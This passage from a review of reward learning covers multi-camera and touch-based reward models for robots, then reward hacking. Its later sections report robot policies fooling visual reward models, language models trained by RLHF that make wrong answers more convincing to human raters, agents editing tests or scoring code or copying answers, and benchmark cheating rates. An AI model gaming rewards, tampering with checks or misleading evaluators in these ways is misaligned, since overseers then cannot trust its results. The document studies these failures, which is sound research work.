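An invented example shows how averaging can fail. Suppose a peg fits a hole only if it is aligned both left to right and front to back. Each alignment is correct half the time, independently of the other. The front camera shows only the left-right alignment, and the side camera shows only the front-back alignment. From one camera alone, the estimated chance that the peg fits is therefore 0.5 if the alignment it shows is correct and 0 if it isn't.

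| Alignment of the peg | True value | Front camera | Side camera | Average of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Left-right only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Front-back only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Averaging the two cameras' estimates leaves the error unchanged, although the cameras together contain all the information needed. It does improve the ranking, since the successful case now scores above all the others, whereas the front camera alone ties it with a failure. On PickCube with unfamiliar camera angles, averaging also left the error almost unchanged (0.099 against 0.101) but improved a measure of how well the estimates ordered moments in time, from 0.80 to 0.83.

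Averaging estimates across cameras can also make them less accurate. Tu and colleagues tested the unadapted Robometer with five cameras. The best camera's estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with the truth. Averaging them with the worst camera's estimates lowered the correlation to 0.43, and averaging all five gave 0.50.

Their alternative puts both videos into the model at once. Robometer divides each frame into patches and uses *attention*, which lets the calculation for one patch use information from others. To avoid using the future, the original model lets each patch use information only from those before it in the sequence. If the two cameras' frames simply alternate, the second camera's frame can use information from the first's, but not the other way round. Tu and colleagues changed the rule so that each frame can use information from frames at the same moment, but none from later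 ones. They also stopped each frame from using the progress estimate made from it, so any estimate it uses from that moment comes from the other camera.

They also gave the model the camera geometry, as six numbers for each image patch that describe the line in space from the camera through that patch. This helps because a gripper moving towards an object may cross the picture in one camera but barely move in another, if it is travelling along that camera's line of sight.

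Their ablations, which compare versions of the model with and without each part, separate the effect of geometry from that of the second view. These are the errors on PickCube at unfamiliar angles:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| One camera | 0.099 |
| Two cameras, scores averaged | 0.101 |
| Both videos in one sequence, original attention | 0.049 |
| Frames from the same moment draw on each other | 0.037 |
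| Camera geometry added | 0.034 |

Putting both videos into one sequence accounts for about three quarters of the improvement over averaging, and camera geometry for about a twentieth. The model with the original attention trained for half as many steps as the two below it, so some of the next drop in error may come from longer training. Geometry helps more with a single camera, lowering the error by 14 to 27 per cent, because it helps the model interpret the image, though it cannot add information the image lacks.

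The gain seems to have come from combining the two cameras, rather than from the fixed camera having a better view. Neither camera was good by itself. The error of an average is never larger than the average of the errors, so on PickCube the fixed camera alone must have had an error of at least 0.106 with the single-camera model.

On a real robot arm with a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the gain was smaller. The average error over three tasks was 0.104 for the fixed camera alone, 0.107 for the wrist camera alone, 0.103 when the two cameras' scores were averaged and 0.081 when both views were processed jointly. These recordings contained no failures, so the researchers imitated setbacks by reversing clips, freezing them or stepping back a few frames. All the comparisons use single training runs.

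### Views that agree without showing the evidence

Tu and colleagues warn that two views can agree even when neither shows the evidence needed to judge progress. In the earlier grasping example, the front and side cameras agreed about the loose fingers, and a better way of combining their images would not have helped.

The same caution applies to a safeguard in the model of Tan and colleagues. The model estimates progress both from the start of the task and back from the goal, and gives less weight to a new estimate when the two differ. They tend to differ in unfamiliar situations, so the check may detect when a policy has reached states where the model is unreliable. But both estimates come from the same images and the same network, so if a pose looks finished from every camera, both can wrongly indicate that the task is done.

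Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, found signs of missing information in a reward model that takes two camera images, one of them from the gripper. They tested whether the model could pick which of two moments had the higher true reward. It was right more than 80 per cent of the time when the rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7, but less often when they differed by more, though larger differences ought to be easier to judge. They attribute this to moments that look alike but have very different rewards, which they also list as a limitation of the model. For example, the model cannot identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper.

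### Extra views that did not help

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared camera views by training policies rather than scoring recordings. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models estimated a robot's progress from pictures, and these estimates were the only reward. On ten simple simulated tasks, policies succeeded more often when the models received only external-camera pictures than when they also received wrist-camera pictures. Also giving the models the first frame of the attempt did not help.

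Schroeder and colleagues suggest that the gripper often blocks or fills the wrist camera's view. In their work with real robots, GPT-5 and Gemini also misread images that combined the two views, sometimes reporting several robots in the scene. The models judged the task less accurately from the combined image, although it contained more evidence. SOLE-R1, the reward model the group trained, takes both views as input.

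*ROVER* (2025) reports the opposite result. It tested methods that use vision-language models to estimate progress from robot videos, and all of them did better with the wrist camera than with fixed cameras to the left and right of the robot, probably because the object or gripper was sometimes hidden from the fixed cameras. Both papers attribute the worse results to occlusion, but for opposite cameras, so a designer cannot assume that either position is generally better.

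*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses cameras at a different point in the process. Each clip of the robot comes from one of four cameras around it, chosen at random. A video-language model scores how well the clip matches a phrase such as "a humanoid robot running". A small second model learns to predict, from the simulator's numerical record of the robot, which of two clips would score higher. This is close to the 2017 method, with the video-language model in place of the human evaluator. The second model supplies a visual reward, which the researchers add to the task's ordinary reward.

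They report that going from one camera to four raised the score by 96 to 98 points, out of a possible 1,000, on three humanoid tasks. Those figures match a comparison with one particular side camera. The results for all four single cameras are more mixed:

| Task | Worst single camera | Best single camera | Random choice among four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 568 | 875 | 749 |
| Walking on slopes | 560 | 658 | 735 |
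| Sitting on a movable chair | 452 | 724 | 757 |

For running, the best camera alone beat the mixture by 126 points. The mixture's advantage is that a designer doesn't need to know in advance which camera is best. The scores average three training runs, and some varied by more than 200 points between runs.

Luo and colleagues also tried giving the video-language model all four views at once. This did worse than one random view on every task they tested, and on sitting it scored 511, about the same as training without any visual reward (512). They suggest that joining the videos breaks up the continuity of fast movements. Another likely reason is that they didn't train the model on joined videos, whereas Tu and colleagues trained theirs to combine two views. The misreadings by GPT-5 and Gemini also fit this explanation.

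Across ten tasks with a robot arm, the average success rate was 0.51 with a wrist camera added, 0.54 with external cameras only and 0.44 with no visual reward. The wrist camera seemed to help where contact near the gripper decides the outcome. Success rose from 0.6 to 0.8 both for pushing an object around a wall and for unplugging a peg, but fell from 0.5 to 0.2 for pushing a block backwards. The researchers ran each task only five times and the results varied widely, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.54 is not evidence that the wrist camera helped or harmed overall.

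### A reward learned from touch

Cameras can't show how firmly two surfaces press together, however they are arranged. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model whose only input is touch. A sensor on each of a gripper's two fingers produces a *deformation map*, which records how far each point of the contact surface moves in three directions. The reward model estimates progress from up to 16 pairs of maps, spread evenly over the attempt so far.

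The reward model learns from three kinds of recording. The first is a successful attempt of length T, where the target at time t is t/T, so it is 0.25 a quarter of the way through. The second plays a successful recording forwards and then backwards, so the model learns that progress can fall. The third is a failed attempt, where the target is 0 throughout.

Touch sensors register almost nothing before contact, so they cannot guide the hand to the object. In simulation, Wu and colleagues therefore kept ordinary reward terms for reaching, lifting, moving and placing. They left out any term for a stable grasp or precise contact to test whether the touch reward could take its place.

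ReWiND is a reward model of the same design that takes video instead of touch. In a successful attempt to assemble gears, its reward rose quickly and then flattened once the gripper reached the object, while the touch reward kept rising until the task was complete. After the gripper reaches the object, success depends on the grip, the direction of force and how the parts meet, and the gripper and parts hide most of this from a camera. This is a single attempt, but it shows that a visual reward can work well early in a task and then lack the information it needs later.

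The touch model also transferred better to new positions, because contact produces similar touch readings wherever the object is. Wu and colleagues trained it with the object in one place, and it still separated successes from failures elsewhere. The video model learned from several positions, but in new ones the gap between its scores for successes and failures shrank from 0.5 to 0.1.

Adding the touch reward raised success at nut threading from 34 to 56 per cent in simulation. Combining touch with the visual reward sped up learning on peg insertion, gear assembly and nut threading, and substantially raised success on peg insertion. This is the study's most direct evidence that touch adds something to vision.

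A hand-written touch reward, which gave the robot reward whenever it held the nut, worked less well than the learned one because it did not distinguish good handling from bad after the grasp. Even when Wu and colleagues gave the policy itself touch readings, it still trained faster with the learned touch reward.

On a real robot, adding the touch reward raised success at picking up a cube from 37 to 97 per cent. The policies with and without it both learned from the same recorded attempts, which a person had labelled as successes or failures. Neither had a visual reward, so the result does not show that touch is better than vision. Some of the gain may also come from having a signal at every step instead of one at the end, which a visual reward could also provide. For a peg, the touch reward raised success by 45 percentage points at picking it up but only 10 at inserting it, although insertion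 depends more on contact.

The model also discards the absolute size of the deformations that the sensors measure. It divides all the maps in a sequence by the largest deformation in that sequence, so that it can work with different objects. A gentle grip and a crushing one therefore give it the same input if the pattern of deformation is the same. A designer who wants to avoid crushing the object would need a separate check on force.

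*OmniTacTune* (2026) includes such a check in a hand-written reward. The robot earns reward for moving the object along a planned path and for stable contact. If the markers on the touch sensor shift too far, the robot gets a large penalty and starts again. A human operator, not the sensors, decides whether the task has succeeded.

### Touch that improves forecasts more than results

Better sensing does not always improve behaviour. In *Compact Visuotactile World Models for Lifting*, Ma (2026) trained policies in simulation to lift a box by 10 cm without pressing harder than 8 newtons. The policies learned inside a model that forecasts the effects of the robot's actions. The reward was a fixed formula that increased with forecast height and penalised forecast force above the limit. Ma compared a version that received images with one that also received touch.

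| | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Error in forecast force, familiar conditions | 0.94 newtons | 0.19 newtons |
| Lifts within the force limit, familiar conditions | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Average of all conditions | 11.4% | 11.9% |

The last row includes boxes with new shapes, weights and surfaces. The difference there was 0.6 percentage points before rounding, with a 95 per cent interval from −2.5 to 3.6. Touch made the forecasts about five times more accurate, but the policies improved only slightly in familiar conditions and not measurably overall. Even the forecasts with touch were less accurate than assuming that the current force would continue, which gave an error of 0.11 newtons.

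Policies that receive extra sensor data directly have had similar difficulties. *RoboTacDex* (2026) tested three such policies on a humanoid robot and found no significant improvement from adding wrist or external cameras. Touch did not raise success rates either, though it changed the typical failure from spinning idly to getting stuck while adjusting. *Learning When to See and When to Feel* (2026) describes earlier findings that simply joining force readings to image features can make results worse, because force sensors are noisy and the network may neglect one of its inputs. A reward model with several inputs has the same learning problem as these policies.

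None of these studies measures what sound or depth images add to a reward. Schroeder and colleagues did not use the force sensors on their robots' wrists in their experiments.

### Recorded attempts and trained policies

The accuracy figures for extra cameras come mostly from attempts that succeeded or failed for ordinary reasons, not from policies trained on the reward model being tested. Error rates measured before such training can greatly underestimate the rates afterwards, as in the earlier example of one action that fools three sensors. The 92.8 per cent that Tan and colleagues measured is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often the model would be right about a robot trained on it.

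Luo and colleagues found that a learned visual score that closely tracked success on recordings did not work as a training reward on its own. On 100 recorded attempts at sitting on the movable chair, the score had a correlation of 0.96 with success. But a policy trained on the visual reward alone scored 2.6 out of 1,000, against 757 when they added the task's ordinary reward. This may not have been observation gaming, because the method rewards the robot for resembling its own best earlier attempts, and a robot that has only ever fallen over has no good attempts to resemble.

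Some of the studies did train policies, but their designs limit what we can learn about gaming. In the real-robot tests of Wu and colleagues, the human labels already separated success from failure, and the policy learned from a fixed set of recordings, so it could not try out new ways to fool the touch sensor. In their simulated tests the policy could experiment, but most of its reward came from terms that used the simulator's record of where things were.

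Tan and colleagues let their model decide when a real robot had finished a task, which it did when its estimate of progress passed 95 per cent. Policies trained on their reward averaged 95 per cent success on eight real tasks, against 68 per cent for an earlier method that rewarded only success. They prove that their additional step-by-step reward cannot change which policy is best according to the model's completion signal, but this does not rule out policies that reach a pose the model mistakes for a finished task. They did not repeat the training with a single camera, so the result does not isolate the value of the extra views. Their tests without "multi-perspective fusion" removed ways of calculating progress rather than cameras.

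The comparison by Schroeder and colleagues comes closest to answering the question, because the policies had no other reward and the simulator recorded whether they succeeded. Adding the wrist camera lowered success rates. We cannot tell from success rates alone whether the policies fooled GPT-5 and Gemini or received a signal too poor to learn from, although in the group's main experiments these models were usually fooled.

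Tu and colleagues write that whether their more accurate estimates would make reinforcement learning faster or more reliable is still an open question. A direct test would train one policy on the single-camera reward and another on the two-camera reward, from the same starting point and for the same amount of time. A sensor that neither reward uses, such as a scale under the object, would count each policy's real successes during training.

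## Training robots against visual rewards

A reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts can be misleading, because training a robot against the model makes failures that the model scores as successes more common. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that low training error does not guarantee low regret, where *regret* is how much less true reward a policy earns than the best policy would.

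### Fooling a classifier

One way to avoid writing a reward by hand is to collect images of finished and unfinished tasks, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* that trial and error takes the robot into situations unlike any in the images. The classifier wrongly rates some of them as successes, and training makes those situations more common. On a real robot arm, policies trained this way never succeeded at pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box or putting a book on a shelf.

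Singh and colleagues proposed a remedy that changed the classifier's labels but not the camera. They trained the classifier to treat images from the policy's own attempts as failures. At regular intervals, they also showed a person the image that the classifier rated most likely to be a success and asked whether it was one. They chose this image because only images that the classifier rates highly can produce undeserved reward. With 25 to 75 such answers and one to four hours of practice, the robot succeeded in every test of all three tasks. Either half of the remedy alone failed completely on one task.

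This works when a person can see the mistake in the image. The evaluators in 2017 mistook a hovering hand for a grasp, and a person who made the same mistake would have confirmed the classifier's error.

### Opening the right drawer and the wrong one

Robots can also exploit a reward while getting better at the task. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already partly open. An attempt counted as a wrong-drawer failure if the arm failed at its task but pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further. The simulator tracked the position of every drawer, which the reward models did not receive, so the researchers could count successes independently of the reward.

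The starting policy, which had learned from demonstrations, opened the middle drawer in 17.2 per cent of attempts and the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent. Most of the remaining 68.7 per cent achieved little.

In five training runs, the reward came from Robometer, the progress model that Tu and colleagues adapted for two cameras. Robometer received eight frames from one camera and the instruction "open the middle drawer", and the reward was its estimated probability of success. In five control runs, the reward was the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run used 5,040 attempts, and the researchers then tested each trained policy on 512 more. They also tried a second reward model, RoboReward-8B, and the more elaborate training recipe that Robometer's developers recommend.

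| Reward used in training | Runs | Change in success (percentage points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's recommended recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer in about 25 per cent of attempts, almost as often as they succeeded (27 per cent). The success rate alone would have suggested that Robometer worked. Wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9.2 points in all five Robometer runs and by at most 4.1 points in the control runs. Three further runs with each of these two rewards gave a similar result.

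The recommended recipe did not help because it relies on the same judgement. It penalises the robot for every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On a separate set of stored attempts, this threshold ended 89 per cent of wrong-drawer failures but only 73 per cent of successes. It ended the failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes, so opening the wrong drawer reduced the robot's total penalty.

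The researchers repeated the experiment with a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards, and compared the same 2,560 test attempts before and after training. Of the attempts that had previously neither succeeded nor opened the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Training mostly turned attempts with neither outcome into attempts that opened a drawer, whether the right one or the wrong one.

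Luo, Xu and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot with a matching cabinet, without further training. They made 120 attempts with the starting policy and 120 with each group of trained policies. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 per cent to 24.2 per cent after training on Robometer, and were 10.0 per cent after training on the true signal. Success rose from 10.8 per cent to 17.5 per cent with Robometer and to 20.0 per cent with the true signal.

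### How an accurate reward model hid the problem

Before training, Robometer looked good by a standard measure of accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1 and a coin toss gets 0.5. Robometer got 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

The failures consisted of 352 attempts that mostly achieved little and 72 that opened the wrong drawer. Against the 352, successes had the higher score with probability 0.914. Against the 72, the figure was 0.539, barely better than chance. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

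(352 × 0.914 + 72 × 0.539) / 424 ≈ 0.850.

The easy failures were so numerous that they dominated the average. Even if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, the overall figure would still have been about 0.76. Something close to this happened with the other starting policy, where the overall figure was 0.813 across all attempts before and after training, but 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts had opened the wrong drawer.

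### Why both outcomes increased

Luo, Xu and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that rewards high scores but penalises large departures from the starting policy. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the frequency of each behaviour by an exponential of its score:

new share = old share × exp(k × score) / total,

where k is the strength of the optimisation pressure and the total makes the new shares add up to 1.

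A simplified calculation gives every attempt the average score of its type. For successes the average was 0.64 and for wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With k = 1:

| Outcome | Old share | Average score | Old share × exp(score) | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.33 | about 23% |
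| Wrong drawer opened | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.26 | about 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.82 | about 58% |

Wrong-drawer failures become more common even though they score slightly lower than successes. Under weak pressure, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is higher than the average over all the attempts it can replace. Here that average is 0.32, and successes and wrong-drawer failures both score far above it.

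The simplification ignores the spread of scores within each type. The researchers instead apply the formula to the 512 individual attempts, with k chosen to match the rise in reward during training. This predicts a rise of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rises, averaged over all eight Robometer runs, were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula can only change how often existing behaviours occur, but training also creates new ones, which may explain part of the difference.

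The spread matters more as the pressure increases, because the highest scores then have the most influence. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the robot's policy fixed and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed random inputs to it. When trained on Robometer's score with one of the two algorithms, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs. In the two runs, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. Training the selector on the true signal instead gave 54 and 58 successes, so good inputs were available.

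In other tasks, the wrong outcome mainly replaces the right one. In the stacking task, the robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a cube of a slightly different red lay nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the wrong cube, it left the right one unstacked. The researchers therefore compared the average score of wrong stacks with that of correct stacks, instead of with the average over all attempts.

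Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from one position, whichever cube it was. With the wrong cube there, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55. The researchers predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and the rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. When the researchers swapped the two cubes, correct stacks averaged 0.73 and wrong ones 0.52, and training eliminated the wrong stacks. Training on the true signal eliminated them in both arrangements.

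This gives designers a test that needs only a few hundred attempts by the starting policy. They label the outcomes, score the attempts, and check whether any kind of failure scores higher than the attempts it could replace. The test was right in all nine studies where the researchers applied it, and in seven of them they made the prediction before training.

The test requires someone to think of the failure in advance, and it covers only failures that the starting policy already produces. If a robot begins with random movements and hides the object from the camera only after thousands of attempts, there may be no examples of that failure to label at the start.

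### A mistake in plain view

The drawer failure is a misjudgement, because the camera showed which drawer had opened. Luo, Xu and colleagues had Robometer score the same 3,584 recorded attempts under different instructions. With "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.747 and those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.602. With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored below 0.02. The score depended on whether the robot was opening a drawer, not on whether it was the one named in the instruction. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake.

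A second camera would show the same upper drawer opening from another angle. That may not help a model that cannot connect the words "middle drawer" with the right part of the picture. The second view might help if it made the order of the drawers clearer, but nobody has tested this.

The researchers also trained a small classifier on 384 simulated attempts with known outcomes, using images from the two cameras that the policy used. Using the classifier's output as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying that output by Robometer's score was not clearly better than using the classifier alone. Because the classifier and Robometer used different cameras, this experiment does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the viewpoint, but the test with changed instructions suggests that the problem was Robometer itself rather than its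 viewpoint.

The researchers also found a fix that needs no labels. After each attempt, the computer restores the simulator's stored state for each of the eight frames, returns every object the instruction does not mention to its starting position, and draws the pictures again. Robometer then scores the new pictures. If the robot opened the upper drawer, they show that drawer in its original position, so the robot seems to have achieved nothing.

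This lowered the average score of wrong-drawer failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. With the new averages, the simplified formula gives about 24 per cent successes and 13 per cent wrong-drawer failures, so wrong-drawer failures should become slightly less common. In real training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, close to the results with the true signal. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, success rose from 19 to 82 per cent and wrong stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of attempts.

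Re-rendering the images without resetting the objects did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unmentioned object had moved by more than 1 mm, made the policy much worse. Of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts, 85 had also nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld the reward from nearly every success.

The repair needs the simulator's full record of where everything is, because a camera watching a real cabinet cannot show what the scene would look like if the upper drawer had not moved. Designers can use the repair when they train in simulation and transfer the policy to a robot, as the researchers did, but not when the robot learns in a real kitchen. It would probably also fail on tasks where the robot has to move something the instruction does not mention, such as a box in front of the drawer.

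### Policies that start from nothing

The drawer policy could already succeed sometimes, but in the main experiments of Schroeder and colleagues, policies started with random movements. A model's progress estimates were again the only reward. Policies trained with the group's own SOLE-R1 reached at least 50 per cent success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 tasks with GPT-5 and 5 with Gemini.

To see why the other tasks failed, the researchers compared two quantities, both averaged over attempts. *Perceived success* is the highest progress the reward model estimated during an attempt, and *true success* is the highest true reward. If perceived success is high and true success is low, the policy has found a way to raise the model's estimates without earning a high true reward. If both are low, the policy has not gamed the model, and the estimates were too flat or noisy for it to learn from.

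Most failures with GPT-5 and Gemini happened because the policy fooled the model, while most failures with SOLE-R1 happened because the reward gave too little guidance. For example, a policy might hover near an object or tap a handle repeatedly while the estimated progress stayed low.

The researchers also examined 100 attempts by hand and classified the main error in each. Most of the errors came from either missing information or misjudgement.

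| Main error | Kind | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief contact or change | Mostly missing information | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Unclear state of an object, such as whether the robot is holding it | Missing information | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Giving credit because the scene looks close to the goal | Misjudgement | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
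| Reporting success that the images contradict | Misjudgement | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The assignment is only approximate for missed contacts. Some happened between the images the model received, or behind the gripper, so they count as missing information. Others changed a few pixels, which the model could in principle have noticed.

With this grouping, missing information accounts for about 63 per cent of SOLE-R1's errors and 25 per cent of GPT-5's. Misjudgement accounts for about 24 per cent of SOLE-R1's and 60 per cent of GPT-5's. A touch sensor might therefore help SOLE-R1 more, by confirming a grasp that its cameras cannot show. GPT-5 more often reported success when the pictures showed failure, for example by interpreting a hidden object as a lifted one, or a hand near an object as a grasp. The sample was small, and both OpenAI and Google have released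 newer models since.

Schroeder and colleagues report that the policies also exploited their control over one of the cameras, learning to position it or the objects so that the reward models would indicate success. A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm, so adding one gives the reward model a new view but also lets the policy control what that view shows.

SOLE-R1's training data affected how easily policies could fool it, even with the same sensor. When the researchers trained it only on videos of near-perfect attempts, plus some of the same videos partly reversed, policies fooled it much more often. This training data included no real failures that looked almost right, and the model rated such failures too highly. When the researchers removed the step in which the model describes what has changed before estimating progress, its estimates became flatter and noisier, and more policies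 failed for lack of guidance.

Similar exploitation occurs when the trained system produces videos instead of controlling a robot. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose video reward models to train video generators that predict what a robot will do. Some of the generated videos hid physical defects behind blur, shadows or objects in the foreground, and one of these scored 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality. Others showed almost no movement, which left few opportunities for defects.

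Their alternative reward gives zero whenever the essential part of the task is not visible, so a robot gains nothing by hiding the object. But a robot that really grasps the object out of view also gets zero, so a policy could fail to learn a task it was doing correctly, much as some policies did with SOLE-R1. Another sensor would reduce this problem if it could confirm the grasp when the camera cannot.

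### The missing comparison

No study seems to have trained the same policy against reward functions that use different sensors and counted how often it earns high reward without doing the task, although several come close.

Wu and colleagues compared touch and visual rewards. They measured how often the trained policies succeeded, but not how often failed attempts still got a high touch or visual score. The drawer experiment shows why the second measurement matters.

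Ateş, Kahraman and Topal (2026), in *RMTL*, trained a simulated arm to lift a cube, using a reward that averaged a vision-language model's scores for six camera views. They show that the average varies more smoothly over two attempts than the score from one wide view. But they did not train a version that differs from the full method only in having one camera. The simulator also gave a bonus for a real lift, which would have made fooling the cameras less worthwhile.

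The robot in *Physical Canvas* (2026) has touch sensors, but the reward for training its policy comes from camera images alone. *Physical Canvas* uses a separate model, which checks whether the images and touch readings are consistent with the same physical situation, to improve the learned simulator in which the policy trains. This model would be a natural candidate for a reward that uses both vision and touch, although, like other agreement checks, it would accept false signals that match each other.

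The clearest example of a missing sensor causing trouble is the cloth-draping task from Singh and colleagues. When the reward depended only on the gripper's position, the robot moved the gripper straight to the target and left the cloth undraped. A policy trained on a reward learned from camera images draped it properly. But the first policy received only the gripper's position as input, while the second received images, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the reward.

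## The same failure in text, code and computer use

The person or program that scores a chatbot's work also sees only part of what matters. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the common proxies that developers use: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and *unit tests* (short programs that run a piece of code and check its output) for working code. Here the state is whether an answer is true, or whether a program works for every input. The observation is whatever reaches the evaluator, such as the text of an answer, a log, a list of passed tests or a screenshot.

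Lang and colleagues point out that people rate ChatGPT's answers without seeing the web pages it has read. An accurate summary of a page and an invented one can therefore look the same to the rater.

### Raters with three minutes

OpenAI never published how often the 2017 hand fooled its evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how often language models fooled theirs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the later name for the 2017 method.

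The researchers used two kinds of task. In one, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (a few thousand words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers could check the model's choices against answers already settled by readers without a time limit, and they could check each program with an average of 34 tests.

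For the questions, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments and another on general preferences between chatbots' answers. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study ran only about 2.4 simple tests each, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests. This crude reward correlated at 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

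They then recruited 35 people to judge answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 computing students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators did not know whether the work came from the model before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong work that evaluators accepted, before and after |
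|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows that the model's wrong answers to the same problems had become more convincing.

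The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's. But the trained model argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more plausible evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, which pushed the evaluators towards running tests. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though training had never used those tests, because the model had learned to pass the kind of test people tend to write.

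The evaluators' errors were mostly misjudgements, since they could see the whole passage or program. The training reward for programs also lacked information, because two easy tests cannot distinguish a working program from one that fails on harder inputs.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained a model on the true reward, which for programs meant passing every test instead of only the two easiest. Correctness improved, and the model's wrong work misled evaluators far less often. Going from two tests to about 34 is like adding sensors, and here it helped. Some of the gain in correctness follows from the design, because the researchers also measured correctness with full test suites.

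The models were small by current standards, and there were only ten students, but later work on AI judges points the same way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which stronger models made errors that were harder for automatic checkers to detect. Zhang also asked two leading models to judge wrong programs that had passed a test suite. They were poor at recognising errors in their own programs, and even the best judge did much better on a weaker model's errors.

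### Current cheating rates

Much recent progress in AI reasoning has come from *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a program called a *verifier* checks the result and gives the reward. Researchers usually call gaming a verifier cheating or reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports agents that changed the tests or the scoring code, which is sensor tampering. Other agents found the answer the scorer used to check their work. A copied answer passes every test because it is correct, and the tests don't check where it came from. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this "solution contamination".

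Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched a public comparison of models in December 2026. Its reward hacking benchmark evaluates whether agents exploit weaknesses in how a task is scored to get a good result without completing the task. These rates, for 25 scenarios, come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

| Model | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
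| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's report, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, recommends aiming for a cheating rate very close to zero because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. An agent that cheated at 0.8 per cent of opportunities, independently each time, would have a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100. However, the scenarios test for cheating, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in ordinary work.

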